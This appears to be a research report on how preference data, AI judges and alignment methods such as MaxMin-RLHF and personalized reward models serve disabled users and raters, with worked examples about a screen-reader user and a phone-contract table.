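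This is good evidence that disabled readers find GPT-4o's notes acceptable. It doesn't show that GPT-4o flags what disabled people flag, because readers can approve of two sets of notes that pick out different phrases. GPT-4o also drafted the merged explanations and corrections in the "human" version, and the researchers then edited them against the original responses. Merging many people's views may also have made those notes harder to read. Participants called them wordy and complained that some corrections didn't match the explanations. A disabled editor working alone might have written better notes.

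The human notes scored slightly higher for identifying ableism in six of the seven stories, while GPT-4o's scored higher for corrections in six. This suggests that people could identify the ableism and GPT-4o could correct it. But one participant objected that GPT-4o had removed a character's deafness, and a model trained on such edits might learn to leave disabled people out.

### Automatic metrics

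An automatic metric replaces the rater with a formula or a small model that scores each text. CLIPScore, a common metric for image descriptions, converts the image and the text into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.

CLIPScore doesn't normally account for where an image appears. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) found that the surrounding article strongly affected how both blind and sighted people rated a description. A photograph of a church may need one description in an article about architecture and another in one about a wedding. Giving CLIPScore the context brought its scores somewhat closer to blind people's ratings. Because context mattered to both groups, the study also supports using sighted people in place of blind raters to judge some qualities.

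*Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) retrained CLIP to favor text that can replace an image over text that merely accompanies one. The researchers compared its scores with blind people's ratings of overall value and of how well they could picture the image. Retraining did not significantly improve how well the scores matched people's judgements about irrelevant details, which screen-reader users have to listen to.

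In the Sightation study, descriptions written with the question-and-answer guide nearly always scored higher on the standard metrics than those written without it. This was true even for the smallest model before training, where the blind teachers slightly preferred the descriptions written without the guide. A metric that nearly always ranks the same kind of description higher will sometimes match the blind teachers' preferences by chance.

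*CANVAS* (Nagarajan, 2026) cites two studies for the claim that common metrics correlate poorly with what blind and low-vision users find helpful. Its own comparison of 150 artwork descriptions shows how crude such measures can be. Two programs that use the same readability formula gave scores that differed by about nine points on average, although both found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's descriptions were the hardest to read among the three AI models. A search for texture words counted "soft" 71 times, but the word often described light. Readability scores also may not reflect how hard a text is to follow by ear.

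### Whose preferences does an AI judge have?

In AI feedback, a language model compares two answers and the developer uses its choice as a preference label. In an evaluation, a model judge makes the same kind of comparison. Both methods are inexpensive, and the developer can tell the model, for example, that the person reading the answers uses a screen reader.

The model judge in the Sightation study agreed with the sighted teachers. It gave the large model an average of 4.10 and the small one 3.65. It agreed with the sighted teachers again in a second comparison where the two groups of teachers disagreed. Kang and colleagues conclude that even a leading model fails to capture blind people's perspective. Their test doesn't fully support this, because they prompted the judge to act as an experienced educator and never mentioned blind readers. The test does show which group the judge agreed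 with by default, and a developer who forgot to specify the audience would get the same result.

A judge's preferences can come from its pretraining, from the raters whose feedback shaped it, and from the instructions it receives. VL-Guide shows how one model's preferences can enter at several stages. GPT-4o mini wrote the requests, polished the descriptions, and scored about 1,570 examples that the researchers used to train an automatic evaluator. The blind participants had disliked the same model's general warnings.

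That evaluator therefore learned from a model's interpretation of criteria that sighted researchers had adapted from a small panel of blind people. Its tests on the VL-Guide data measure how well it predicts sighted raters' scores, so repeating any mistake those raters share about blind people's needs would improve its result.

Repeating the judgement doesn't solve this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that checking whether raters agree doesn't remove a bias they share. If one model labels every pair, its errors may all be in the same direction, and a majority vote among three copies of it would mostly keep them.

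### Simulated people

A developer can also ask a model to answer as a particular person, such as a 60-year-old blind woman with little money. Researchers call this a simulated persona. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how language models represent disability, cites work by Hu and Collier that found such simulation difficult, especially when the model gets no examples to learn from.

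Most simulations also leave out what happens when a person uses a device. According to *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (2026), existing simulators focus on recommendation systems or general behavior and don't model the physical difficulty and frustration of a disabled person using a faulty interface. Berber and Oğuztüzün's synthetic villagers had the same limitation.

Personas can also repeat stereotypes, including positive ones. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Persona-L, a system that lets designers chat with simulated people with Down syndrome. It draws on published accounts of real lives and describes what a person can do as well as what they find hard. Ten caregivers and professionals reviewed it, and the researchers concluded that stereotypes could still come from the training data,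 the tone of the answers and the interface. Their paper describes the common belief that people with Down syndrome are always cheerful and affectionate. A persona built on that belief might approve of every answer and so be useless as a rater.

The researchers added a detector for stereotyped sentences. For Down syndrome stereotypes, it scored 99 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed and false detections. But people wrote only 30 of the original examples, and GPT-4 expanded these into 500 more, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4's phrasing.

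The ten reviewers were also proxies. Wu and colleagues cite research in which caregivers reported accurately on several aspects of a person's quality of life, and a caregiver may be the best available source when someone can't give feedback directly. But a parent might prefer an answer that tells an adult with Down syndrome to ask for help, while the adult would rather have steps to follow alone. Researchers can find such differences only by comparing proxies directly with the people they stand in for, such as text-simplification experts with people with intellectual disabilities.

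*NeuroDivSim* (2026) uses simulation more cautiously. Its language model generates explicit, editable assumptions about how someone might use an interface, and the tool shows how those assumptions affect a fixed task. The paper rejects "surrogate participation", the use of simulation in place of neurodivergent people. A designer can inspect and dispute an assumption such as "this user forgets a column heading after five cells" more easily than a persona's opinion.

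### When is a proxy defensible?

A proxy is most reliable when it can check the answer directly. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), eight sighted people rated instructions for correctness and usefulness. The researchers relied on them to verify correctness, but acknowledged that their usefulness scores probably didn't match blind people's preferences. In the phone-contract example, a sighted person can confirm the prices and a program can confirm that the table has marked headings, but neither can determine whether a listener would find the cheapest contract.

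The target group should also help choose what to check. *NeuroDivSim* cites research showing that judgements based on accessibility guidelines do not necessarily match the problems disabled users have. A proxy could therefore apply the guidelines perfectly and still miss those problems.

Developers then need to test the proxies by having real members of the group judge the same answers. Suppose blind raters judge 100 randomly chosen pairs that sighted proxies have already labeled, and their choices match the proxies' on 80. The proxies' error rate is then probably between 12 and 28 percent. Several blind people should split those 100 pairs, because one person's labels would mostly show how well the proxies predict that person.

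Whether 20 percent is a lot depends on how often blind raters agree with each other. If two of them also agree on only 80 percent of pairs, the proxy does about as well as another blind rater would. If they agree on 95 percent, the proxy is missing something they have in common.

As with agreement tests for applicants, the overall figure can hide where the errors are. The proxies might match blind raters on 72 of 80 pairs that differ in accuracy or tone, but on only 8 of 20 that differ in layout. If the developer published only the total of 80 out of 100, the proxies would look fairly reliable, even though they did worse than chance on layout. With the errors broken down by type, the developer could leave accuracy checks to sighted raters and save the blind raters' limited time for layout pairs.

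## What happens when missing groups are recruited as raters?

Researchers in Switzerland and Austria recruited people with intellectual disabilities, whom rater pools usually leave out, and used their choices to train models to rewrite sentences in easier German. Experts usually produce the training data for this task, called text simplification, although people with intellectual disabilities are among the main readers of simplified text. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization* (Gao, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that four of the participants compared the models' writing from before and after this training, and three preferred the writing from before.

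### A rating tool for people who find reading hard

Fifteen people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities took part, along with four experts in text simplification. The participants with disabilities saw two simplified versions of a sentence from the news and chose one by pressing the button below it, which read, in German, "I understand this text better." The chosen text turned green, and raters could return to earlier pairs or submit their work at any time. The researchers left out the original sentence to reduce the amount of reading.

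A coordinator read the instructions and consent form aloud in simple language and demonstrated some examples. Each person then worked alone on a tablet, with the coordinator in the room. Participants earned 10 euros an hour. These arrangements removed some of the barriers found in commercial rating work, such as crowded pages, but reading still took time. In the final round, the experts judged about 180 pairs an hour and the target group about 60.

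Thirteen people with a background in computational linguistics, not the target group, chose which simplifications to compare. For each sentence, the models generated 20 simplifications at a time, and one of the 13 picked two that seemed faithful, accessible and different in approach. This step could have removed versions that only the target group would have liked. The resulting dataset, HF4ATS, has 3,009 pairs that at least one person from each group judged.

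### How consistent were the choices?

Gao and colleagues mixed about 40 to 45 repeated pairs into most raters' work. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how consistently each rater judged the repeats, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect consistency. The four experts scored between 0.38 and 0.76. The ten target-group members with results scored between −0.05 and 0.30, with seven below 0.07.

Members of the target group also rarely agreed with one another. On Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for several raters, they scored between −0.02 and 0.02, depending on which model wrote the texts. The experts scored between 0.25 and 0.54.

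The tool placed the texts at random, but the target group chose the left-hand text only 37 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the experts. Some of the target group's choices therefore probably depended on a text's position, perhaps because people favored the text they read last.

The researchers don't report how often the two groups agreed. In the nearest substitute, a test of models trained on the experts' choices, the models did about as well as a coin flip at matching the choices of the four most consistent members of the target group.

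This doesn't show that the two groups want different texts, because no model could have predicted such inconsistent choices well. Suppose a rater has a settled preference on every pair but acts on it only with probability p, and otherwise picks the other text. If the preferred text is equally likely to be on either side, the rater's kappa on repeated pairs is

(2p − 1)²

The most consistent member of the target group had a kappa of 0.30, so even a perfect model of this person's preferences would match only about 77 percent of their choices. At the ten raters' average kappa of 0.07, the limit is about 63 percent. For an expert with a kappa of 0.75, it is 93 percent.

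### Did training on the group's choices help?

The researchers first trained three language models to simplify text, using professional examples. They then trained two versions of each with DPO, one on the target group's choices and one on the experts'. They first tested the six resulting models on about 300 held-out choices from each group, checking whether DPO had made the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected one, which would happen half the time by chance.

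The four experts and the four most consistent members of the target group then compared texts from before and after DPO, with 50 pairs for each model.

| Starting model | Whose choices trained it | Match with that group's held-out choices | How often each of four raters preferred the text from after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo-Llama | target group | 52% | 36%, 40%, 46%, 56% |
| Llama | target group | 51% | 30%, 38%, 40%, 50% |
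| LeoLM-Mistral | target group | 44% | 40%, 42%, 48%, 58% |
| DiscoLeo-Llama | experts | 61% | 46%, 68%, 72%, 74% |
| Llama | experts | 61% | 30%, 54%, 56%, 60% |
| LeoLM-Mistral | experts | 61% | 44%, 52%, 56%, 68% |

The target group's raters did not significantly prefer any of the three models trained on their group's choices. On average, they picked the text generated after DPO over the text generated before it 44 percent of the time. The researchers tested only for an improvement, so they didn't establish whether this slight preference for the models before DPO was more than chance.

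Training worked better for the experts, who as a group significantly preferred one of their three models. With the one dissenter excluded, they significantly preferred two. The dissenter was the most consistent of the four experts and one of two who could see the original sentences. Automatic scores suggest that DPO moved the texts further from the meaning of professional simplifications, and the dissenter may have noticed this. But the other expert who saw the originals mostly liked the trained models.

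Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can succeed for groups as well as individuals, but their evidence supports the claim about groups only for experts.

The study also lacked an important comparison, because members of the target group saw texts only from models trained on their own group's choices, never from those trained on the experts'. On a German readability formula where lower scores mean easier text, the expert-trained models scored 4.0 to 4.8 and the models trained on the target group's choices scored 5.7 to 6.2. People with intellectual disabilities might have preferred the expert-trained models, or found that their texts left out something useful. The study therefore can't show whether experts are good proxies for these readers.

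Using only the four most consistent target-group raters seemed to help. Agreement with held-out choices rose from 51 to 61 percent for one model and from 44 to 58 percent for another, but fell slightly for the third. However, the researchers tested these models on choices by the same four people, which were probably easier to predict. A developer that selected raters this way would also discard most of the group it set out to include.

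### Preference or comprehension?

People with intellectual disabilities may be able to judge text even if their choices between two versions are inconsistent. The raters sometimes had trouble choosing because the versions were very similar or both acceptable, and the published description of the tool mentions no way to mark a tie. Gao and colleagues suggest a training method called KTO, which only requires raters to judge one text at a time as good or bad, but they have not yet tested it with this group.

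It may also work better to check what people understood. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) had 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 without read texts on a tablet. Some texts were originals, and experts or a model had simplified the others. The app showed little text on the screen, and three people from the target group's educational program had helped test it before the study.

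The researchers compared multiple-choice questions, difficulty ratings, response times and reading speed. For participants with intellectual disabilities, the questions were the most reliable measure of how easy a text was. A developer could turn such results into preference data by marking a text as better when more readers answer correctly. Each label would take longer to collect, and the labels would not capture qualities such as a patronizing tone.

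### Blind people judging descriptions

In studies with blind and low-vision raters, the raters have mostly evaluated finished systems. Two of these studies concern audio description, the spoken narration of what a video shows, and their results look very different from each other.

Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 blind and low-vision people for *VideoA11y*. Each watched five videos twice, once with descriptions by novices and once with descriptions that GPT-4 Vision wrote using 42 professional guidelines. Without knowing the source, participants preferred the AI version in 180 of 200 choices. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked seven blind and low-vision people to compare descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Flash with professional ones. They preferred the professional version in 15 of 28 comparisons (53.6 percent).

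The quality of the human descriptions probably explains much of the gap. Teams of one sighted and one blind writer produced the professional ones. The sighted writer drafted the script and fitted it into the pauses, and the blind writer then listened to the whole video and checked that it made sense. An AI description that easily beats a novice's may only roughly match one from such a team.

The seven-person result is also imprecise. Even if the 28 comparisons were independent, 15 wins for the professional version would be compatible with a true preference rate of about 36 to 70 percent. Some participants liked the denser AI descriptions for travel and action videos but preferred the professional ones for vlogs with a lot of talking, so an overall winner would be of little use to them.

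In the larger study, participants also rated the AI versions more accurate (8.1 out of 10, compared with 5.6). They could notice when a description contradicted the soundtrack, but not when it gave the wrong shirt color. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore had sighted raters check descriptions against the picture and asked blind listeners whether the narration worked on its own.

In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) studied descriptions of university lectures. Four blind and low-vision students in Switzerland each judged the same 400 pairs, using a tool the researchers had designed for screen readers from the start. For each pair, the students heard both descriptions in the same synthetic voice, chose one or marked them equal, and gave a short reason.

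The raters' overall agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.14. Agreement was 70 percent on pairs designed to differ in one respect, such as length or wording, but only 53 percent on ordinary pairs. The researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from differences in taste and how much from close calls or the strain of judging by ear.

The students tended to prefer longer descriptions, contrary to the researchers' accessibility standard. An AI judge applying that standard matched only 16.5 percent of their choices on pairs designed to differ in length. Their preference seems to conflict with that of the blind teachers in the Sightation study, who valued succinctness. But the students heard each description by itself. In the actual lectures, half of the available pauses lasted half a second or less, so a long description would often have overlapped with the lecturer's speech. Even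 a fully accessible rating task can fail to reveal problems that arise in actual use.

Psychias and Gao trained models with DPO too, but on pairs ranked by an AI judge or constructed from the standard. They used the students' choices only for evaluation, so the study doesn't test whether training on blind people's preferences helps.

### Helping to write the rules

Recruits can also help decide what the labels mean. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) worked with eight participants, seven of whom stutter, to develop guidelines for labeling recordings of stuttered speech. Wu, who led the research, also stutters. The labels are for speech recognition rather than chat assistants, but both kinds of labeling have the same problem when annotators don't share the experience they are labeling.

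Sep-28k, a widely used English dataset, consists of three-second speech clips labeled for stuttering by people who probably don't stutter. Researchers who stutter reviewed 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter. The original annotators had often heard stuttering where the reviewers heard ordinary speech. This kind of disagreement accounted for 288 of the 323 over prolonged sounds.

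Charan, a participant who had worked on that review, compared a block, in which speech gets stuck, to bumping repeatedly into a jammed door, and a prolonged sound to slowly pushing open a heavy one. The two can sound alike to a listener, and he told them apart by how stuttering feels.

People who stutter also disagreed with one another. In one recording, Charan heard a brief block that Wu could barely hear even after a replay. He listened for changes in breathing, while Jia, a speech therapist who stutters, advised against giving breathing too much weight.

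Wu proposed that one person label a recording and others review it in turn, to avoid a majority vote. Two participants have since taken on revising the labels as understanding changes. This process gives people time to explain an unusual judgement, although the last reviewer may have the most influence. Tang and colleagues did not train a model on the new labels, so the effect of those labels on speech recognition is unknown.

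Some projects ask communities for rules instead of labels. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight focus groups with 44 people from four US communities: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants rated sample chatbot conversations for appropriateness, explained their ratings and then discussed them for 90 minutes. The researchers turned the discussions into rules for a chatbot. Such discussions can reveal reasons that a choice between two answers does not record.

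None of STELA's groups focused on disability, and the samples they judged concerned toxic or hateful speech, so participants had little reason to propose a rule about tables or reading level. *CALMA* (2025) points out that STELA's researchers curated those samples on themes set in advance. To limit their own bias, the researchers had taken the themes from outside experts on harmful online speech. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a test for health chatbots that involves communities earlier, with members helping to collect the data as well as judge the answers.

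### Finding enough raters

In Rechkemmer and Yin's survey, 25 of 1,097 workers, or 2.28 percent, had difficulty seeing. The chance that a random team of 40 from such a workforce includes no one who has difficulty seeing is (1 − 0.0228)^40, or about 40 percent. A team would need 130 people to bring that chance below 5 percent. At the survey's rate, finding 100 such raters would mean screening about 4,400 people, more than Community Alignment's entire rater pool.

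Screening can be cheap, since paying 4,400 people $15 an hour for two minutes each costs about $2,200. False answers are a bigger problem. If 1 percent of the 4,300 people without difficulty seeing tick the wrong box, by accident or to get the work, 43 of them will join the 100 who do have difficulty and make up 30 percent of the group. Recruiting through organizations of blind people would reduce this error but would miss people who have no contact with those organizations.

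With a quota, a developer keeps recruiting until it has a set number of people from a group. Oversampling means setting that number higher than the group's share of the population would require, so that there are enough people to study. Reweighting then corrects the overall results by giving each label a weight equal to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters have difficulty seeing, compared with 2.28 percent of the population. To match the population, the developer gives each of their labels a weight of 0.23 and everyone else's a weight of 1.09. The developer can then estimate the population's overall preference and still learn about the smaller group from 100 people. If only two of the 1,000 raters had difficulty seeing, each of their labels would need a weight of 11.4, so two people's habits would represent those of 23, and if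 none did, weighting could not correct for their absence.

Reweighting also cancels the extra influence that oversampling gives a group. In this example, the 100 raters again carry 2.28 percent of the total weight, so a single reward model would still score the majority's layout higher. To learn what these raters need, the developer has to keep their labels identifiable.

A quota for "disabled people" would be easier to fill but might not help. Of the 181 disabled workers in Rechkemmer and Yin's survey, 25 had difficulty seeing, so a random sample of ten workers would include none of those 25 about 23 percent of the time. Smith and colleagues' study of ableist language included 76 participants with mental health conditions, 31 with vision impairments and 20 with intellectual or learning disabilities. These groups are unlikely to have the same difficulty reading a nine-column table.

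Even "blind and low-vision" is a broad category. Six of Li and colleagues' 40 participants were completely blind, and the rest had some sight. Someone who enlarges a table may lose sight of its column headings, while someone who listens to it has to remember them. To learn about tables, a developer could ask raters how they usually read a screen, which would sort them better than a diagnosis and require them to reveal less about their health.

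### Privacy and disclosure

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing health data, including data about disability, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and research with suitable safeguards can be another. An employer can't easily rely on consent, because workers may not feel free to refuse.

Gao and colleagues argue that building user profiles of people with intellectual disabilities is unethical and, in many places, illegal, so they trained their models on the group's choices without individual profiles. Consent can also be difficult when someone else makes a person's legal decisions. All target-group participants in Säuberli and colleagues' study could legally sign for themselves, which made consent simpler but could exclude people with more severe disabilities.

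Developers can reduce the risk by collecting and sharing less. Psychias and Gao's tool ran offline on the students' own devices, and the researchers replaced names with codes in their analyses. They also recorded each student's age and field of study. A classmate might recognize one of four blind students from their age and field, so these details need as much protection as names.

Disclosing a disability can also harm a rater's career, since the vendor that learns of it may decide who gets the next project. Tatianna, who took part in Tang and colleagues' study, recalled a job interview where her stutter was taken for a lack of competence. A separate organization could hold the disability records and give the vendor only a code for each rater.

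Some people prefer public credit to anonymity. STELA's participants identified themselves by two letters, but all eight people in the stuttering study agreed to be identified by their real names. Several of them lead or volunteer for stuttering organizations.

### Pay, tokenism and speaking for others

Paying disabled raters can reduce their benefits. Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for disabled and older people with little money, generally falls by $1 for every $2 of earnings above $85 a month. Someone with no other income who earned $1,000 in a month from 20 hours of rating would lose about $457 in benefits. Recipients who live alone can also lose eligibility if they have more than $2,000 in countable savings.

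Unpaid work avoids this problem, but people then give their time for free, as Psychias and Gao's students did for 400 pairs each. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) argues for compensation because participation can otherwise become exploitative. STELA paid $75 an hour. A developer could pay a fair rate, offer independent advice on benefits before people sign up, and let them limit their hours or spread the work over several months.

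Recruitment can also be tokenism, when a company advertises that disabled people took part but gives them no influence. Giving them control over the material is one safeguard. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers signed contracts with three disability organizations representing blind and low-vision people and people with dwarfism. Over three to four months, each organization received financial support to choose and annotate its own library of 400 images. Gao and colleagues' raters had much less control, since they could only choose between texts that other people had selected.

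A few recruits also can't speak for everyone with the same disability. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DisaBench's four annotators could not represent the full range of disabled people's views. Suppose 70 percent of blind users prefer sentences to a table. One randomly chosen blind rater would give the wrong impression 30 percent of the time. A panel of four would show a clear majority for sentences only 65 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent for a panel of 25.

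This calculation assumes a random sample of blind users, which small studies rarely have. Tang and colleagues warn that their participants may be better off and more comfortable with technology than most people who stutter. Similarly, even if 25 blind students from one university agreed completely about tables, their answers could be a poor guide to what a blind pensioner with an old phone can use.

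## How can training serve groups whose preferences conflict?

Even if a large and varied panel of blind users clearly preferred sentences to a table, most sighted raters would still prefer the table. A developer who knows this could give everyone the same answer, vary the answers, or adapt them to each user.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralistic model that roughly match these options:

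- An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers according to a perspective or attribute that someone specifies, such as a philosophy or a culture.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

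Matching the distribution of raters' preferences is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but it works badly when some users can't use certain kinds of answers. In the earlier phone-contract example, where one rater in ten used a screen reader, the pool chose the table 66 percent of the time. A model that matched the pool would write a table for about two users in three, whoever they were, so a screen-reader user would get a usable answer only about a third of the time. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model produces common answers more often even when those answers are harmful.

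An Overton pluralistic model could give both the sentences and the table. This would work for listeners if the sentences came first, because they could stop before the table. It could also help some people with little money, who could ask how to relax and pick the free option from a varied list. But the answers would be longer, and people with little time or poor memory would have to sort through them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover several perspectives, so the developer doesn't have to run a separate model for each community, but users still have just as much to read.

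A steerable model fits best because a screen-reader user needs answers that work every time. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steering. Steering requires information about the user's need, which most preference data doesn't record, so researchers have developed training methods that require different amounts of information about raters.

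### Predicting a spread of rewards

Distributional preference learning requires the least. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled reward models follow the Borda count, designed it for data with no information about who made each choice. The reward model gets the usual prompt, two answers and a choice, but it predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one score. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

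Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts the curves to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward levels, so the distribution can have any shape.

Anonymous choices can show that raters differ in how useful they find an answer, but only if raters compare it with more than one alternative. Suppose they also compare the table with a vague sentence that names the cheapest contract but omits its price. The table would nearly always win if everyone found it useful, so if it loses one time in ten, some raters probably can't use it.

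The method can also estimate how much hidden context affects a dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in reward that the answers explained. In the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for Anthropic's helpfulness labels and 0.77 for its harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected that raters were applying different standards without any data on which standard each rater used.

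A developer can then train an assistant cautiously by using a low estimate of each answer's score, such as the 1st percentile of its range. In a test on jailbreaks, the version with fixed reward levels scored the harmful answer higher 32.1 percent of the time when it used average scores and 13.4 percent when it used the 1st percentile. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent. The bell-curve version's rate of scoring the harmful answer higher fell less, from 30.5 to 20.3 percent, and its helpfulness accuracy dropped by two percentage points.

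If the model recovered the true spread in the phone example, the 1st percentile for the table would be a loss of 12 units, so the assistant would write sentences instead. This would change if screen-reader users made up less than 1 percent of the pool, because the 1st percentile would then fall among the sighted raters. The method also doesn't show why people disagree. Frank medical advice may have a wide spread too, and an assistant that avoided every divisive answer could become bland. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend examining the answers with the most hidden context before deciding how to handle them.

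### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which trains an assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. The developer must know which comparisons came from the same rater and choose the number of groups in advance, but needs no demographic labels.

The algorithm starts with one reward model per group. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the assistant. At each step it finds the group with the lowest average reward and changes the assistant to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

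In the experiment with simulated raters who wanted either elementary or PhD-level answers, the algorithm sorted every rater correctly by the fourth round. The trained assistant beat the original model 57.5 percent of the time by one group's standard and 60.0 percent by the other's. An assistant trained on a single pooled reward, with equal numbers from each group, beat it 56.0 and 52.0 percent of the time.

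This is a modest gain. The win rates come from 50 prompts, so eight percentage points amount to four prompts. The two groups were also easy to separate because they were the same size and had opposite instructions. Real screen-reader users may agree with sighted raters on most pairs and differ only on wide tables, so the algorithm might group raters by the tone they prefer rather than by whether they use a screen reader.

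If the algorithm did find the right groups, it would choose the sentences, because the table leaves screen-reader users 12 units worse off. It would do so even if only one person in a thousand used a screen reader. The other 999 would each get a slightly less convenient answer so that one person could use theirs. That may be reasonable for a phone contract, but the rule would require the same choice if the majority had far more to lose.

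Identifying the worst-off group is also technically difficult because preference data determines only the differences between rewards within each group. A developer could add 100 to every reward for screen-reader users without changing any predicted choice, and the sighted group would then always appear worst off.

Measuring regret avoids this problem. A group's regret is the reward from its best possible answer minus the reward it actually gets, so any constant added to both cancels out. Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO describes MinMax-DPO, which minimizes the largest regret of any group. If the table gives screen-reader users a regret of 12 and the sentences give sighted users a regret of 1, the rule equalizes the two groups' average regret by having the model write the table one time in thirteen. Screen-reader users would then occasionally get an unusable answer. The developer could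 prevent this by requiring the same layout every time, and the rule would then choose the sentences.

*MPO* (2025) relates MaxMin-RLHF to a weighted average of the groups' rewards. The MaxMin objective is this average with the weights chosen to make it as low as possible. In the phone example, all the weight would go to screen-reader users whenever the assistant wrote a table.

### Learning one person's preferences

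A developer can also try to predict what each user wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without asking for personal details. A small network, called an encoder, summarizes a few of a person's choices as a list of numbers. The reward model then scores each answer using both the text and this summary. Training rewards accurate predictions of the person's other choices and penalizes summaries that differ too much from a standard bell curve.

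A user who had picked sentences over tables several times would get a summary similar to those of raters who usually made the same choice. The assistant could then write in sentences for that user without knowing that they use a screen reader.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, and removed the pairs on which they agreed. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 predicted their choices correctly 49.8 percent of the time, and the personalized one did so 74.8 percent of the time. With four simulated users, personalization raised accuracy from 53.5 to 61.5 percent.

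New users would have to answer two to eight preset questions, a small burden for most people but a larger one for slow readers. The people with intellectual disabilities who compared simplified German sentences judged about 60 pairs an hour, so eight similar pairs would take them about eight minutes. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number that Poddar and colleagues' method needed.

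Inconsistent answers also make personalization harder. The method still beat earlier ones when a quarter of a user's answers were reversed at random, but it did no better than an ordinary reward model when half were. Under the simple model of inconsistency described earlier, the average rater with an intellectual disability in the German study chose against their own settled preference about 37 percent of the time. Personalization might therefore help people with intellectual disabilities less than other users, even though their needs differ more from the default.

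Results from real raters are much weaker. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared personalized reward models on 1,287 people from PRISM. An ordinary pooled model predicted 64.4 percent of choices, and earlier personalized methods, including that of Poddar and colleagues, did no better, at 61.5 to 64.4 percent. One reason is that each person supplies so little data. *EXACT* (2026) reports that the average PRISM participant provides about 19.5 comparisons, and some only about ten. In the same paper, reward adapters trained separately for each user in a sample were 49.6 to 58.9 percent accurate, depending on the starting model.

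Cai and colleagues' own method shares more between users. It learns a few basic reward functions for everyone and gives each person a set of weights:

personal reward = w₁ × (basic reward 1) + w₂ × (basic reward 2)

The method also learns starting weights that it can adjust quickly from a few of a new user's choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) similarly combines shared functions with personal weights, but uses an encoder to estimate the weights.

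During training, Cai and colleagues give extra weight to the half of users whose choices are hardest to predict. Their method correctly predicted 64.9 percent of choices on PRISM with the same underlying model as most competing methods, and 65.3 percent with a newer one. But for the worst-served tenth of users, it predicted only 37.9 percent, well below chance. Removing the extra weight lowered that figure by less than one point, and focusing on only the hardest-to-predict tenth made results worse.

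The figure for the worst-served tenth probably exaggerates the problem. Each person had only about three conversations in the test set, so some would score badly by chance. But the figure does show that an average can hide poor results for some people.

### Drawing a representative panel

Sana and colleagues changed who has a say in training and left the reward model as it was. They borrowed sortition, the selection of citizens' assemblies by lottery. Their algorithm uses a lottery to choose among panels of PRISM raters that match US adults on seven recorded characteristics. It sets the odds to make the smallest chance of selection for any rater as large as possible, then does the same for the next smallest, and so on.

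A developer can train on one panel drawn from this lottery or keep everyone's data and weight each rater by their chance of selection. In both cases, the developer first averages each rater's comparisons so that people who rated more answers don't gain extra influence.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 with DPO and tested them on 3,000 questions based on principles that about 1,000 US adults helped write. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers. The model trained on the panel beat the one trained on all PRISM raters 61.8 percent of the time, despite using data from 145 people instead of 1,394. The weighted version won only 52.0 percent of the time.

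The panel's advantage may depend partly on which people the lottery picked, since the main experiment used only one draw. Only 56 of the 145 people lived in the US. The test measured agreement with public principles, so it provides no evidence about whether answers were easier to use.

Sortition would do little for the screen-reader user even if PRISM had recorded disability. At the rate in Rechkemmer and Yin's survey, a panel of 145 would include about three people with difficulty seeing. They would be represented in proportion to their numbers, but the other members would still outvote them on whether responses should use tables.

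### What each rule would choose

The table applies these rules to the original phone example, in which one person in ten uses a screen reader. It shows the effect of each rule compared with writing sentences for everyone, assuming that each method learns what it is supposed to.

| Rule | What the assistant writes | Sighted user | Screen-reader user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, or a panel with the same mix of people | table | +1 | −12 | −0.3 |
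| Match the pool's distribution | table 66% of the time | +0.7 | −7.9 | −0.2 |
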